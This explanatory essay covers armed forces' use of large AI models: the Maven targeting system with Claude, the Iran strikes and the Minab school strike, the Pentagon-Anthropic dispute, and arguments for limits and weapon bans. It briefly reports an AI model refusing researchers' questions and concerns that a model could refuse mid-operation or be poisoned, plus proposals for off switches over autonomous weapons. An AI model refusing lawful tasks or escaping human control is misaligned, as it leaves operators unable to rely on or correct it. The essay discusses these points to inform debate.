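# Military use of large AI models, and whether restraint by democratic states can limit it

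## What armed forces use large models for, and who could restrain them

Large models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text or other data and can be used for many tasks. Armed forces now use them for paperwork, intelligence analysis, planning and preparing air strikes. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, offers them to more than three million staff. Its commanders relied on software containing a large model when they attacked Iran on February 28, 2026.

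People disagree about whether anyone can limit the military use of large AI models. Restraint here means choosing not to build, supply or use a system, or setting limits on doing so. People often talk past each other because they have in mind different uses, such as writing a memo, drawing up a target list or letting a drone pick its own target, and different people doing the restraining.

### How a large model works

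A large model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer's software has the network predict each next word fragment in a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. With enough training, the network can continue almost any text, which allows it to summarise, translate, answer questions and write code. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data to change its knowledge or behaviour. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and decline some requests (refusals). A military customer can use it to adapt a model to staff jargon.

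The output can vary from one day to the next. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot about its own military uses and got a different list when they repeated the conversation. They regard this unpredictability as a significant hindrance to adoption. Yet the same model, with no military fine-tuning, summarised a handbook and a mission report well. (It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken.)

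A model also has no information about recent events unless an application supplies it. Applications usually do this through retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the user's question. The model tends to repeat any errors in those documents. The Pentagon's version of Gemini retrieves cached Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (2026), and some service members worry that those results could corrupt the answers.

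### From the developer to the soldier

The Pentagon mostly buys its models. In July 2025 it gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Each model then needs a host, which can be a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle that already runs secure data centres for the government, or a prime contractor that builds the model into its own product. TechSpot describes Anthropic's Claude as one of the few models available in classified settings, largely through software from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor.

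Next, for security approval, an official must grant an "authority to operate", which is formal permission to run the software on a given network. This takes so much paperwork that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents (models set up to carry out multi-step tasks) to do part of it, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The Pentagon also grades hosting environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, as Vincent explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put seven companies' products on those classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). TechSpot's list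 adds Oracle.

Soldiers use the model only at the end of this chain, through an application such as a chat window or a map with a list of targets beside it. Reaching that stage can take months. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for its general staff platform on February 9, 2026, but staff could not open it until August 31.

Each link gives someone a chance to refuse or to set terms. The developer can write a usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with its model. A host can decline to carry the model, an official can withhold approval, and a commander can choose not to use the application. The developer of an open-weight model can withhold little except its help, because it has published the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them without its consent. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its open Nemotron models.

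### Uses, from the office to the weapon

More military staff probably use large models for office work than for anything else. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, in December 2025, with Gemini as the first model. Staff use it to write memos, slides and award packages, and officials have used it to prepare reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, meant for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for Government, meant for uses including market research and supply chains (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

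The Pentagon counted one million GenAI.mil users by February 2026 (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), 1.3 million by May 1, and 1.7 million by July. In September an official said more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The earlier figures count everyone who had ever logged in, so the September figure, if it is a true weekly count, is much stronger evidence of regular use. All of these figures come from the Pentagon, and they measure access, which is weak evidence of how much work the models do or how well they do it. BGR found users who doubted that the platform offered more than basic clerical help.

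Intelligence summaries carry more risk, because an analyst may never see what a summary left out. Planning software goes further and proposes courses of action, including which unit should attack, from where and with which munitions. Johansson and Riihonen questioned Copilot at length about using large models to follow a military situation. The chatbot eventually answered that the models suit long-term analysis better than ongoing situations that call for immediate judgement, and it listed delays among the risks, but its answer is not a test result.

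Less is public about cyber operations. On May 1 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, confirmed that Anthropic remained shut out as a supplier but called its Mythos model, which has advanced hacking capabilities, a "separate national security moment". His remark shows interest but is not evidence of a cyber operation.

Target lists and the control of weapons are the most consequential uses, and people often confuse them. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software that ranks a thousand sites for a commander is decision support, however fast it works. An officer who approves every recommendation without time to examine it is still formally using decision support, but the practical difference from autonomy becomes small.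 Fox News (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied in February any wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, judges that large language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions, but reports that Palantir expects their role to grow and could imagine them making such decisions autonomously.

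### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the main American decision-support system for targeting, and is older than the large models inside it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts. The tool used computer vision, which detects objects in images. Google, the original AI contractor, let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir took its place and built the Maven Smart System, which brings many data feeds onto one screen. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function.

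Disputes over civilian deaths also predate the large models. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died. A survivor said that the men were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The number of strikes that Maven aided in that period remains classified. A rule that covered only large models would not have restricted this kind of targeting.

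Palantir and Anthropic merged Claude with Maven in late 2024 so that users could question the system in ordinary language. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior officers), rank the targets by importance, and, after a strike, have it review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", an established programme in the Pentagon's long-term plans, by the end of the fiscal year.

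### Venezuela and Iran

Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, lists the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, among those in which US authorities used Claude. TechSpot does the same, and neither describes what the model did. It may have summarised intelligence or helped to locate Maduro, and the difference matters a good deal, but the public record is too thin to establish its role.

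Much more has come out about Iran. Two people familiar with the work told the Post that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Albergotti describes a narrower role for Claude, which scanned and summarised documents for Maven while Maven suggested and ranked targets. Both accounts could be true, since the summaries may feed the ranking, but nobody outside can say how much of the target list came from Claude. Hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in a dispute over its usage policy. Claude was still in use only because he allowed six months for the removal. Iran has since accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude, as International Business Times reported in *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). The accusation agrees with what American sources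 had told reporters, but it adds little evidence because Iran is a party to the war.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count of April 8, more than 13,000 in 38 days. That average of about 340 a day fits an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 300 to 500 a day after the third week. It is harder to establish how much AI contributed to this pace. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes; the Los Angeles Times carried the investigation as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies Maven, claims that planners got through more than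 twice as much per day with significantly fewer analysts. The Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

A high strike rate also does not show whether the software helped to win anything. The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

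Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying on March 11 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Palantir agrees that the military remains responsible. None of the published accounts discussed here describes a strike that software ordered by itself. Critics mostly criticize the quality of the human decision. Feldstein calls the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small", and Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become a formality because people defer to the machine (automation bias).

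### The strike on the school at Minab

The gravest allegation of civilian harm concerns the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead reach at least 175. The White House dismissed the UN finding and maintains the United States does not target civilians.

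The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed the conversion years before the attack, and one analyst logged changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. So the old label went into Maven, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. It then passed the human reviews that every target goes through. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

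The same officials also describe causes unrelated to AI. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening blow, which left less time to check targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of that team reviewed the site.

Some observers blame people almost entirely. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, pointed to the human analysts who had compiled the target lists over decades. He argues that AI might well have caught the mistake, since even an internet search turned up the school. Lawfare (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the Defense Department, not to the use of AI in targeting. The Bloomberg account is later and comes from people inside the inquiry, so it is the better guide to what staff expected of Maven. But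 those people spoke anonymously, and as of November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People had left a false record in place, the software moved it quickly through the process, and some reviewers relied on the software for a check that Palantir added only afterwards. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in a target's file but still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It remains unconfirmed whether Claude, as distinct from the rest of Maven, ever handled the Minab record.

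### Who could restrain, and what restraint could change

A company can refuse to sell, attach a usage policy to the sale, or train its model to refuse certain requests. It has less control once the armed forces depend on the product. A person familiar with Maven told the Post that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could invoke government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

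A state acting alone can bind its own forces by law, budget or military order. Such a limit can apply to every supplier, so the armed forces cannot escape it by changing contractor. But it does not bind a rival such as China or Russia, and the next government may undo it, as Hegseth did with the civilian-harm teams the previous administration had built up.

States can agree on limits by treaty or by a looser declaration. Only such agreements could also bind rivals, who would have to consent, and there must be some way to tell whether they comply.

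Claims that restraint works, or that it is futile, are hard to assess until they specify what it is supposed to change. There are four candidates:

- Whether a use happens at all. A ban on autonomous weapons aims at this.
- When it happens. A refusal or a slow approval may only postpone a use, but a delay can leave time for testing, or for a war to begin before the tool is ready.
- Who supplies it. If another company steps in, which is called substitution, the armed forces may get much the same capability under a different name.
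- Under what rules it happens. After Minab, Central Command tightened the procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike. The use went on, with more checking.

One act of restraint can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. Google's departure from Maven clearly changed the supplier but did not end the programme. It is much harder to tell whether the departure also slowed Maven or changed the rules under which analysts used it, because nobody can observe how the project would have gone had Google stayed.

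## The case that armed forces will adopt large models whatever civilians decide

Google left Project Maven and the project carried on without it. Some people conclude that refusals of this kind are pointless, because armed forces will get large models one way or another. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Large models are general-purpose. Whatever makes a model better at reading reports or writing code for a bank also makes it better at doing so for an army, so military value arrives with civilian progress.
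2. Armed forces can replace a supplier that refuses, either with a rival company or with an open-weight model.
3. Adversaries will not wait.
4. Secrecy hides what armed forces do with the models, so outsiders cannot enforce limits.

People draw three conclusions from this, often together: that some military use is certain, that restraint makes no difference to it, and that restraint is therefore wrong. The premises support some of these conclusions much better than others. Some use is all but certain, because the models' general usefulness gives armed forces the means and rivalry gives them a motive. The claim that restraint is futile depends mainly on replacement and secrecy. The claim that restraint is wrong needs a separate moral premise, since none of the premises concerns what anyone ought to do.

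### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth gave the official version of this argument in a January 9, 2026 memo to senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and concludes that "speed wins".

Most of the memo consists of orders to move faster. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon must treat this as a primary purchasing criterion. Programme managers must build systems from interchangeable parts so that they can swap components at commercial speed. One of seven showcase projects develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A "Barrier Removal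 Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth accepts that moving quickly carries risks, but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as people intend. He doesn't estimate either risk, and the balance could easily be different for preparing a slide deck than for drawing up a target list.

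The memo also gives some reason to doubt that adoption will happen whatever civilians decide. Hegseth is a civilian, and so is the president whose executive order he cites. He tells every service and combatant command to name an official in charge of integrating AI, ties future funding partly to how much staff use the systems, and orders a review of budgets for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Much of the memo would be unnecessary if adoption were going to happen at this pace anyway. It is good evidence that adoption will be fast under this leadership, but weaker evidence that it would be as fast under another.

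### Objections to the premises

Large AI models are so general that their military value is hard to deny. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sorts the Pentagon's uses of AI into office work, intelligence and warfighting, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use*. He says an intelligence analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images today could review a million with software that looks for anomalies.

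But a generally capable model may still be unfit for a particular military task. Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Civilian progress also leaves armed forces with work to do before they can get value from a model. An official quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) gets as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where the official cannot build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

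Hegseth wants to remove the obstacles. In a January speech he described barriers to data sharing, approval, testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. That is a reasonable answer for the inbox but a poor one for testing, which is how the Pentagon would find out whether Amodei is right.

A meeting on February 24, 2026 cast some doubt on the claim that the Pentagon can replace any supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors, but he also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. A buyer with equally good alternatives would have little reason to do that. Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, authorised for the Pentagon's classified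 networks. Michael has since called dependence on a single model a mistake.

Whether the Pentagon can replace a supplier that refuses a request depends on how many other capable suppliers exist and whether they all refuse the same thing. The Pentagon has responded by buying from several at once, and by September Michael estimated that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic. If every company refused, the Pentagon could still use an open-weight model, provided it was good enough for the task. These options only get around refusals by companies. A law binds the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses, so the ease of replacing a supplier is no reason to think a law would be futile.

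Michael's favourite example to support the claim that adversaries will not wait is a hypersonic missile from China that leaves 90 seconds to respond. The attacker's speed limits the time for a decision, and a defender who insists on slow human decisions may lose the missile's target. He makes the same case for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some interceptors in orbit, where AI might help distinguish warheads from decoys.

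The example is persuasive about missile defence, but it does not carry over to every other use. The speed of Chinese missiles does not justify analysing Americans' browsing records, for instance. Even missile defence may not need a large model, since navies have had automated guns against incoming missiles for decades. The premise can also make itself true. In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, so two states may end up racing because each expects the other to. Defenders of the premise can reply that a state in such a race cannot safely drop out alone, whoever started it. I think that is a serious objection to unilateral restraint, but it does not apply to limits that both sides accept.

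Pentagon officials do not press the point about secrecy, but the court record lends it support. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, has no direct view of how the military uses Claude, and cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means. After the Maduro raid, by Michael's account, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how the military had used the model, and he treated the question as an attempt to obtain classified information. (Anthropic disputes his version of the exchange.)

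Still, a developer can withhold a model or train it in a particular way without seeing how the military uses it. Officials and military lawyers also see much that the public does not. The Pentagon's conduct is the best evidence that written limits have some effect even in secret. Michael spent three months trying to get Anthropic's terms out of the contract, when he could have signed them and let the military quietly ignore them. He insists that the Pentagon has always complied with the law, and anyone who believes him should expect written limits to have some effect. Doubting him strengthens the case that limits are futile, but it also makes the word "lawful" less reassuring.

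### Why certain use does not make restraint futile

If all four premises are true, armed forces are certain to make some use of large models, but a sergeant drafting an award citation with Gemini would be enough to make that claim true. To show that restraint makes no difference, someone would have to show that the same uses would happen either way, at the same time, with equally good tools and under the same rules.

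The simplest effect of losing a supplier is delay. If an army needs eight months to replace one and a war begins in the fourth month, it fights the opening campaign without a model. The substitute may also be better or worse at the task than the original, which matters a lot if the task is checking a target.

The rules for military use of a model can change while the use continues. Michael himself wants safeguards, so long as they are "tuned for military applications", as he put it in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He disagreed with Anthropic about who writes the limits and how far they reach, a dispute that would make little sense if limits had no effect. Both sides moved during the talks. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On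 March 4, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk (a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its contracts), Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft that they were "very close". The talks failed, so Anthropic cannot claim to have won a limit, but the terms were evidently open to negotiation.

### Why the Pentagon wants "any lawful use"

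Hegseth justified the clause in his memo on the grounds that the Pentagon must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to start writing the clause into every contract for AI services.

Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that the contract he inherited contained 25 pages of things he could not do, including planning missile or bomb strikes, an ordinary part of military work. He then tried to negotiate exceptions scenario by scenario. Anthropic granted one for a drone swarm that attacks a sleeping base. For the 90-second missile, he says, the company suggested that he call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic has called this account "patently false". Whichever version is right, nobody can foresee every exception that an organisation of three million people will need, and permission for any lawful use is much easier to administer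 than a list of bans.

Michael's other reason is fear of interruption. He says the exchange about the Maduro raid left a Palantir executive worried that Anthropic might withdraw its software or add a block in the middle of an operation. Fortune (2026) reports that he also worries a rogue developer could "poison the model".

Two courts have considered these fears and ruled differently. Judge Lin found on August 27 that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the government had backed away from its claim of a backdoor. Justice Department lawyers had argued in July that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), but the government conceded that this is no more true of Claude than of competing models.

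The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 under a different statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only a reasonable concern about reliability, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent by the developer. The majority pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to Anthropic's claim that one possible operation would violate its terms. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

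The appeals court's reasoning makes the fear of interruption more plausible than Judge Lin's order does, because a model that refuses at the wrong moment can get people killed regardless of what its developer wants. The "any lawful use" clause does little about that danger, because it removes a ban from a contract, while a refusal comes from the model's training. The Pentagon can find and correct such refusals only through testing and further training. The fear also counts against the claim that restraint is futile, since a supplier's limits make a difference if they could stop an operation.

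### Who should decide how a country fights

To conclude that restraint is wrong, one still needs a moral premise. One possibility is that people should not make pointless gestures, but a gesture that changes nothing harms nobody, and many people think they may refuse to take part in something even when others will do it. A stronger premise is that withholding a useful tool endangers soldiers, as Trump charged on February 27 when he accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk. That could be true, but only if the company's restraint has an effect, so nobody can consistently make this charge and also claim that restraint is futile.

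The argument from democratic authority is better than either, and it does not depend on inevitability. Decisions about war can kill people and commit a whole country, so in a democracy they belong to officials whom voters can remove, acting under laws that elected legislators have passed. A company that becomes hard to replace and reserves the right to forbid lawful uses holds part of that power without having been elected. Its good intentions do not solve the problem, because the same right that lets one company block surveillance it considers dangerous would let another block the defence of an ally it dislikes.

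Michael argues that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He also objects to how Claude is trained. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), he described Claude's constitution, the document of values that Anthropic builds into the model, as an attempt to impose corporate laws on Americans. The D.C. Circuit gave the elected side some support when it held that the secretary's responsibility included balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

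The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, adds an argument about the military's dependence on its suppliers. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, contends that a company cannot sell into the defence system, market itself as indispensable, and then claim the right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. Her colleague Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

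Thayer's concession narrows the argument considerably, because it leaves companies free to refuse to sell. Anthropic would say that it also leaves them free to set conditions. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A buyer who dislikes a contract term can decline to sign, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor. The institute replies that the choice is no longer free once commanders depend on the product. That was a fair description of early 2026, but the charge that a company holds a veto weakens with every supplier the Pentagon adds, because the company becomes easier to replace.

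Small Wars Journal (2026) instead attacked Anthropic's standing to object, arguing that a company that speeds up the loss of civilian jobs cannot credibly claim moral authority over military uses. Even if Anthropic is inconsistent, it can still be right about what its model cannot safely do.

The harder objection to the democratic argument is that the law has gaps. Amodei argues that AI can combine scattered public data, such as location records and browsing history, into a profile of any citizen, and that existing law did not anticipate this. "Any lawful use" would then permit things that Congress has never considered. Michael answers that surveillance law has been through the democratic process and that mass surveillance is not the Pentagon's job. He also asks why Anthropic may gather internet data at scale when he may not. That is a fair question, although Anthropic, unlike a government,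 cannot arrest people or use military force against them.

On autonomous weapons, he points to regulations that the Pentagon has issued over many years. To the extent that these are internal policy and not statute, the Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth told Michael's office to set up, could waive them. The board may not do so, but the possibility makes the regulations a weaker assurance than an act of Congress. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a related warning, made in an October brief by seventeen former officials who served under presidents of both parties. They warn that if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, the threat of one will discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

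The most consistent democratic reply is for Congress to close the gaps itself. The armed forces would then have to obey under Michael's reasoning, which rests on the authority of elected civilians to decide which uses are lawful.

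## The cases for use within limits, for bans and for limits agreed among states

People who think restraint can work differ on what to restrain. Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but rule out a few uses. Humanitarian groups want states to prohibit certain weapons, and some engineers refuse military work altogether. In 2026 employees and executives of AI companies also began asking governments to agree on how fast anyone may build more capable models, which is a different aim from limiting how armies use the models they have.

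### Amodei's case for arming democracies within limits

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from a fear of autocracy. A dictator today needs people to carry out his orders, and most people are willing to be inhumane only up to a point. AI systems would remove that check. A country far enough ahead in AI might also overpower the others. Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter it, because a very capable AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda also might never reach a clear moment when a nuclear threat made sense.

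He thinks countries can defend themselves against drones and cyberattacks, but only with AI about as powerful as the attacker's. He therefore wants companies to supply AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, and says he sees no other way.

Amodei and Hegseth largely agree up to this point, since both describe a race that democracies must not lose. Amodei adds that a government can turn the same tools on its own citizens. Democracies normally have safeguards against that, but AI tools need so few operators that a small group could get around those safeguards. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. His rule is to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

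He applies the rule to four uses. He calls mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and for AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves.

Anthropic's two contract limits cover only two items on this list, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26. The two reasons would stop applying under different conditions.

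His reason for limiting surveillance is that the law predates AI's ability to build profiles of citizens from scattered data, which the US government can buy without a warrant. His January essay gives a more disturbing example, in which the government records every conversation held in public. He thinks that would probably be constitutional, and AI could transcribe the recordings and work out most citizens' loyalties.

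Better models make this problem worse, so the reason will still hold as the technology improves, unless Congress changes the law. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* closing the gap that lets agencies buy such data for bulk analysis. If Congress did that, a company would have much less need for its own clause on the subject.

In February he argued that the most advanced models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but he says it did not accept. This reason is explicitly temporary, since it would disappear once a model did well enough in realistic tests. A limit that rests on it alone is likely to expire, perhaps within a few years.

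Amodei also worries that these weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". A general who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, but with a drone army he might need only a handful of people. Making the drones more reliable increases this danger, because they would serve a coup better than erratic ones. The February statement mentions oversight only briefly, but the need for it is the better long-term reason for a limit.

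In June he proposed matching rules, under which autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal panel or a court might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and obey it. He would also ban all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including in police work. A judge with an off switch could probably act against a long campaign of repression but could not stop a single unlawful strike that was over in 90 seconds.

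These limits allow most military work. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic was comfortable with about 98 to 99 percent of the uses the Pentagon wanted, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. Some critics think the company is too close to the security state to police it. The Decoder reports that they point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration service track migrants. The partnership is awkward for a company so concerned about domestic surveillance, though it doesn't show that Claude is used in that tracking.

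The position also depends on democracies staying democratic. Amodei concedes that the safeguards against domestic abuse are already eroding in some of them. If the safeguards erode faster than Congress writes new ones, it is a mistake to arm the government first and limit it later. He would answer that waiting lets China take the lead, and he considers its government the most likely to build an AI-enabled dictatorship. His argument cannot settle how much risk to accept from one's own government to reduce the risk from another.

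### The case for banning some weapons

In *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, asks states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict, and those that target people. It would allow others under restrictions on their targets, on how long and over what area they operate, and on how a person supervises them. States could keep a ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched its campaign in 2013, seeks a treaty along similar lines. States have discussed the subject at the United Nations for more than a decade.

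Three arguments support a ban, and they differ in how well they would survive better technology.

The laws of war require attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These judgements depend heavily on context. A man digging beside a road may be burying a mine or clearing a ditch, and a farmer may carry a rifle. The balance between harm and gain can also change after launch, for instance if a family takes shelter next to the target.

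A large model has more general knowledge than the object detectors in older weapons, so it might handle the man by the road better. But its failures are harder to predict, and an enemy will try to cause them.

The usual reply is that soldiers make these mistakes too, often because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people. If he is right, the argument from distinction would favour the machine. The argument therefore has the same weakness as Amodei's point about reliability, although its supporters can fairly ask for a lot of evidence that machines do better, because tests cover only situations that somebody thought of.

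A court can punish a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian. When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian whom nobody meant to kill, the commander did not choose that person, the programmer wrote no instruction to kill him, and nobody can punish a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires somebody to bear responsibility for deaths like this.

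Defenders of the weapons say that the commander who releases one is responsible for what it does, as with artillery. This argument is fairly strong when the commander could have foreseen the result, but much weaker for a large model, whose own developers often can't say why it produced a particular output.

Responsibility can be unclear even when people approve every strike, as the dispute over who was to blame for Minab shows. If this can happen with decision-support systems, a ban on autonomous weapons addresses only part of the problem.

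One argument against autonomous weapons is that they violate human dignity. An autonomous weapon reduces a person to sensor readings that match a target profile. Nobody looks at the victim, recognises a human being and decides that this death is justified, and nobody can show mercy. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation". The argument doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs, because a perfectly accurate one would still kill people in this way.

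Critics of the dignity argument point out that a landmine or a shell doesn't recognise its victims either, and that civilians might well prefer a weapon that kills fewer of them. Supporters can reply that a gunner at least decides to fire on a particular place at a particular time. This is a real difference, but a small one when the gunner can't see who is there. The argument will be decisive for people who think the manner of a killing matters in itself, but not for those who mainly count deaths.

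### Keeping out of military work

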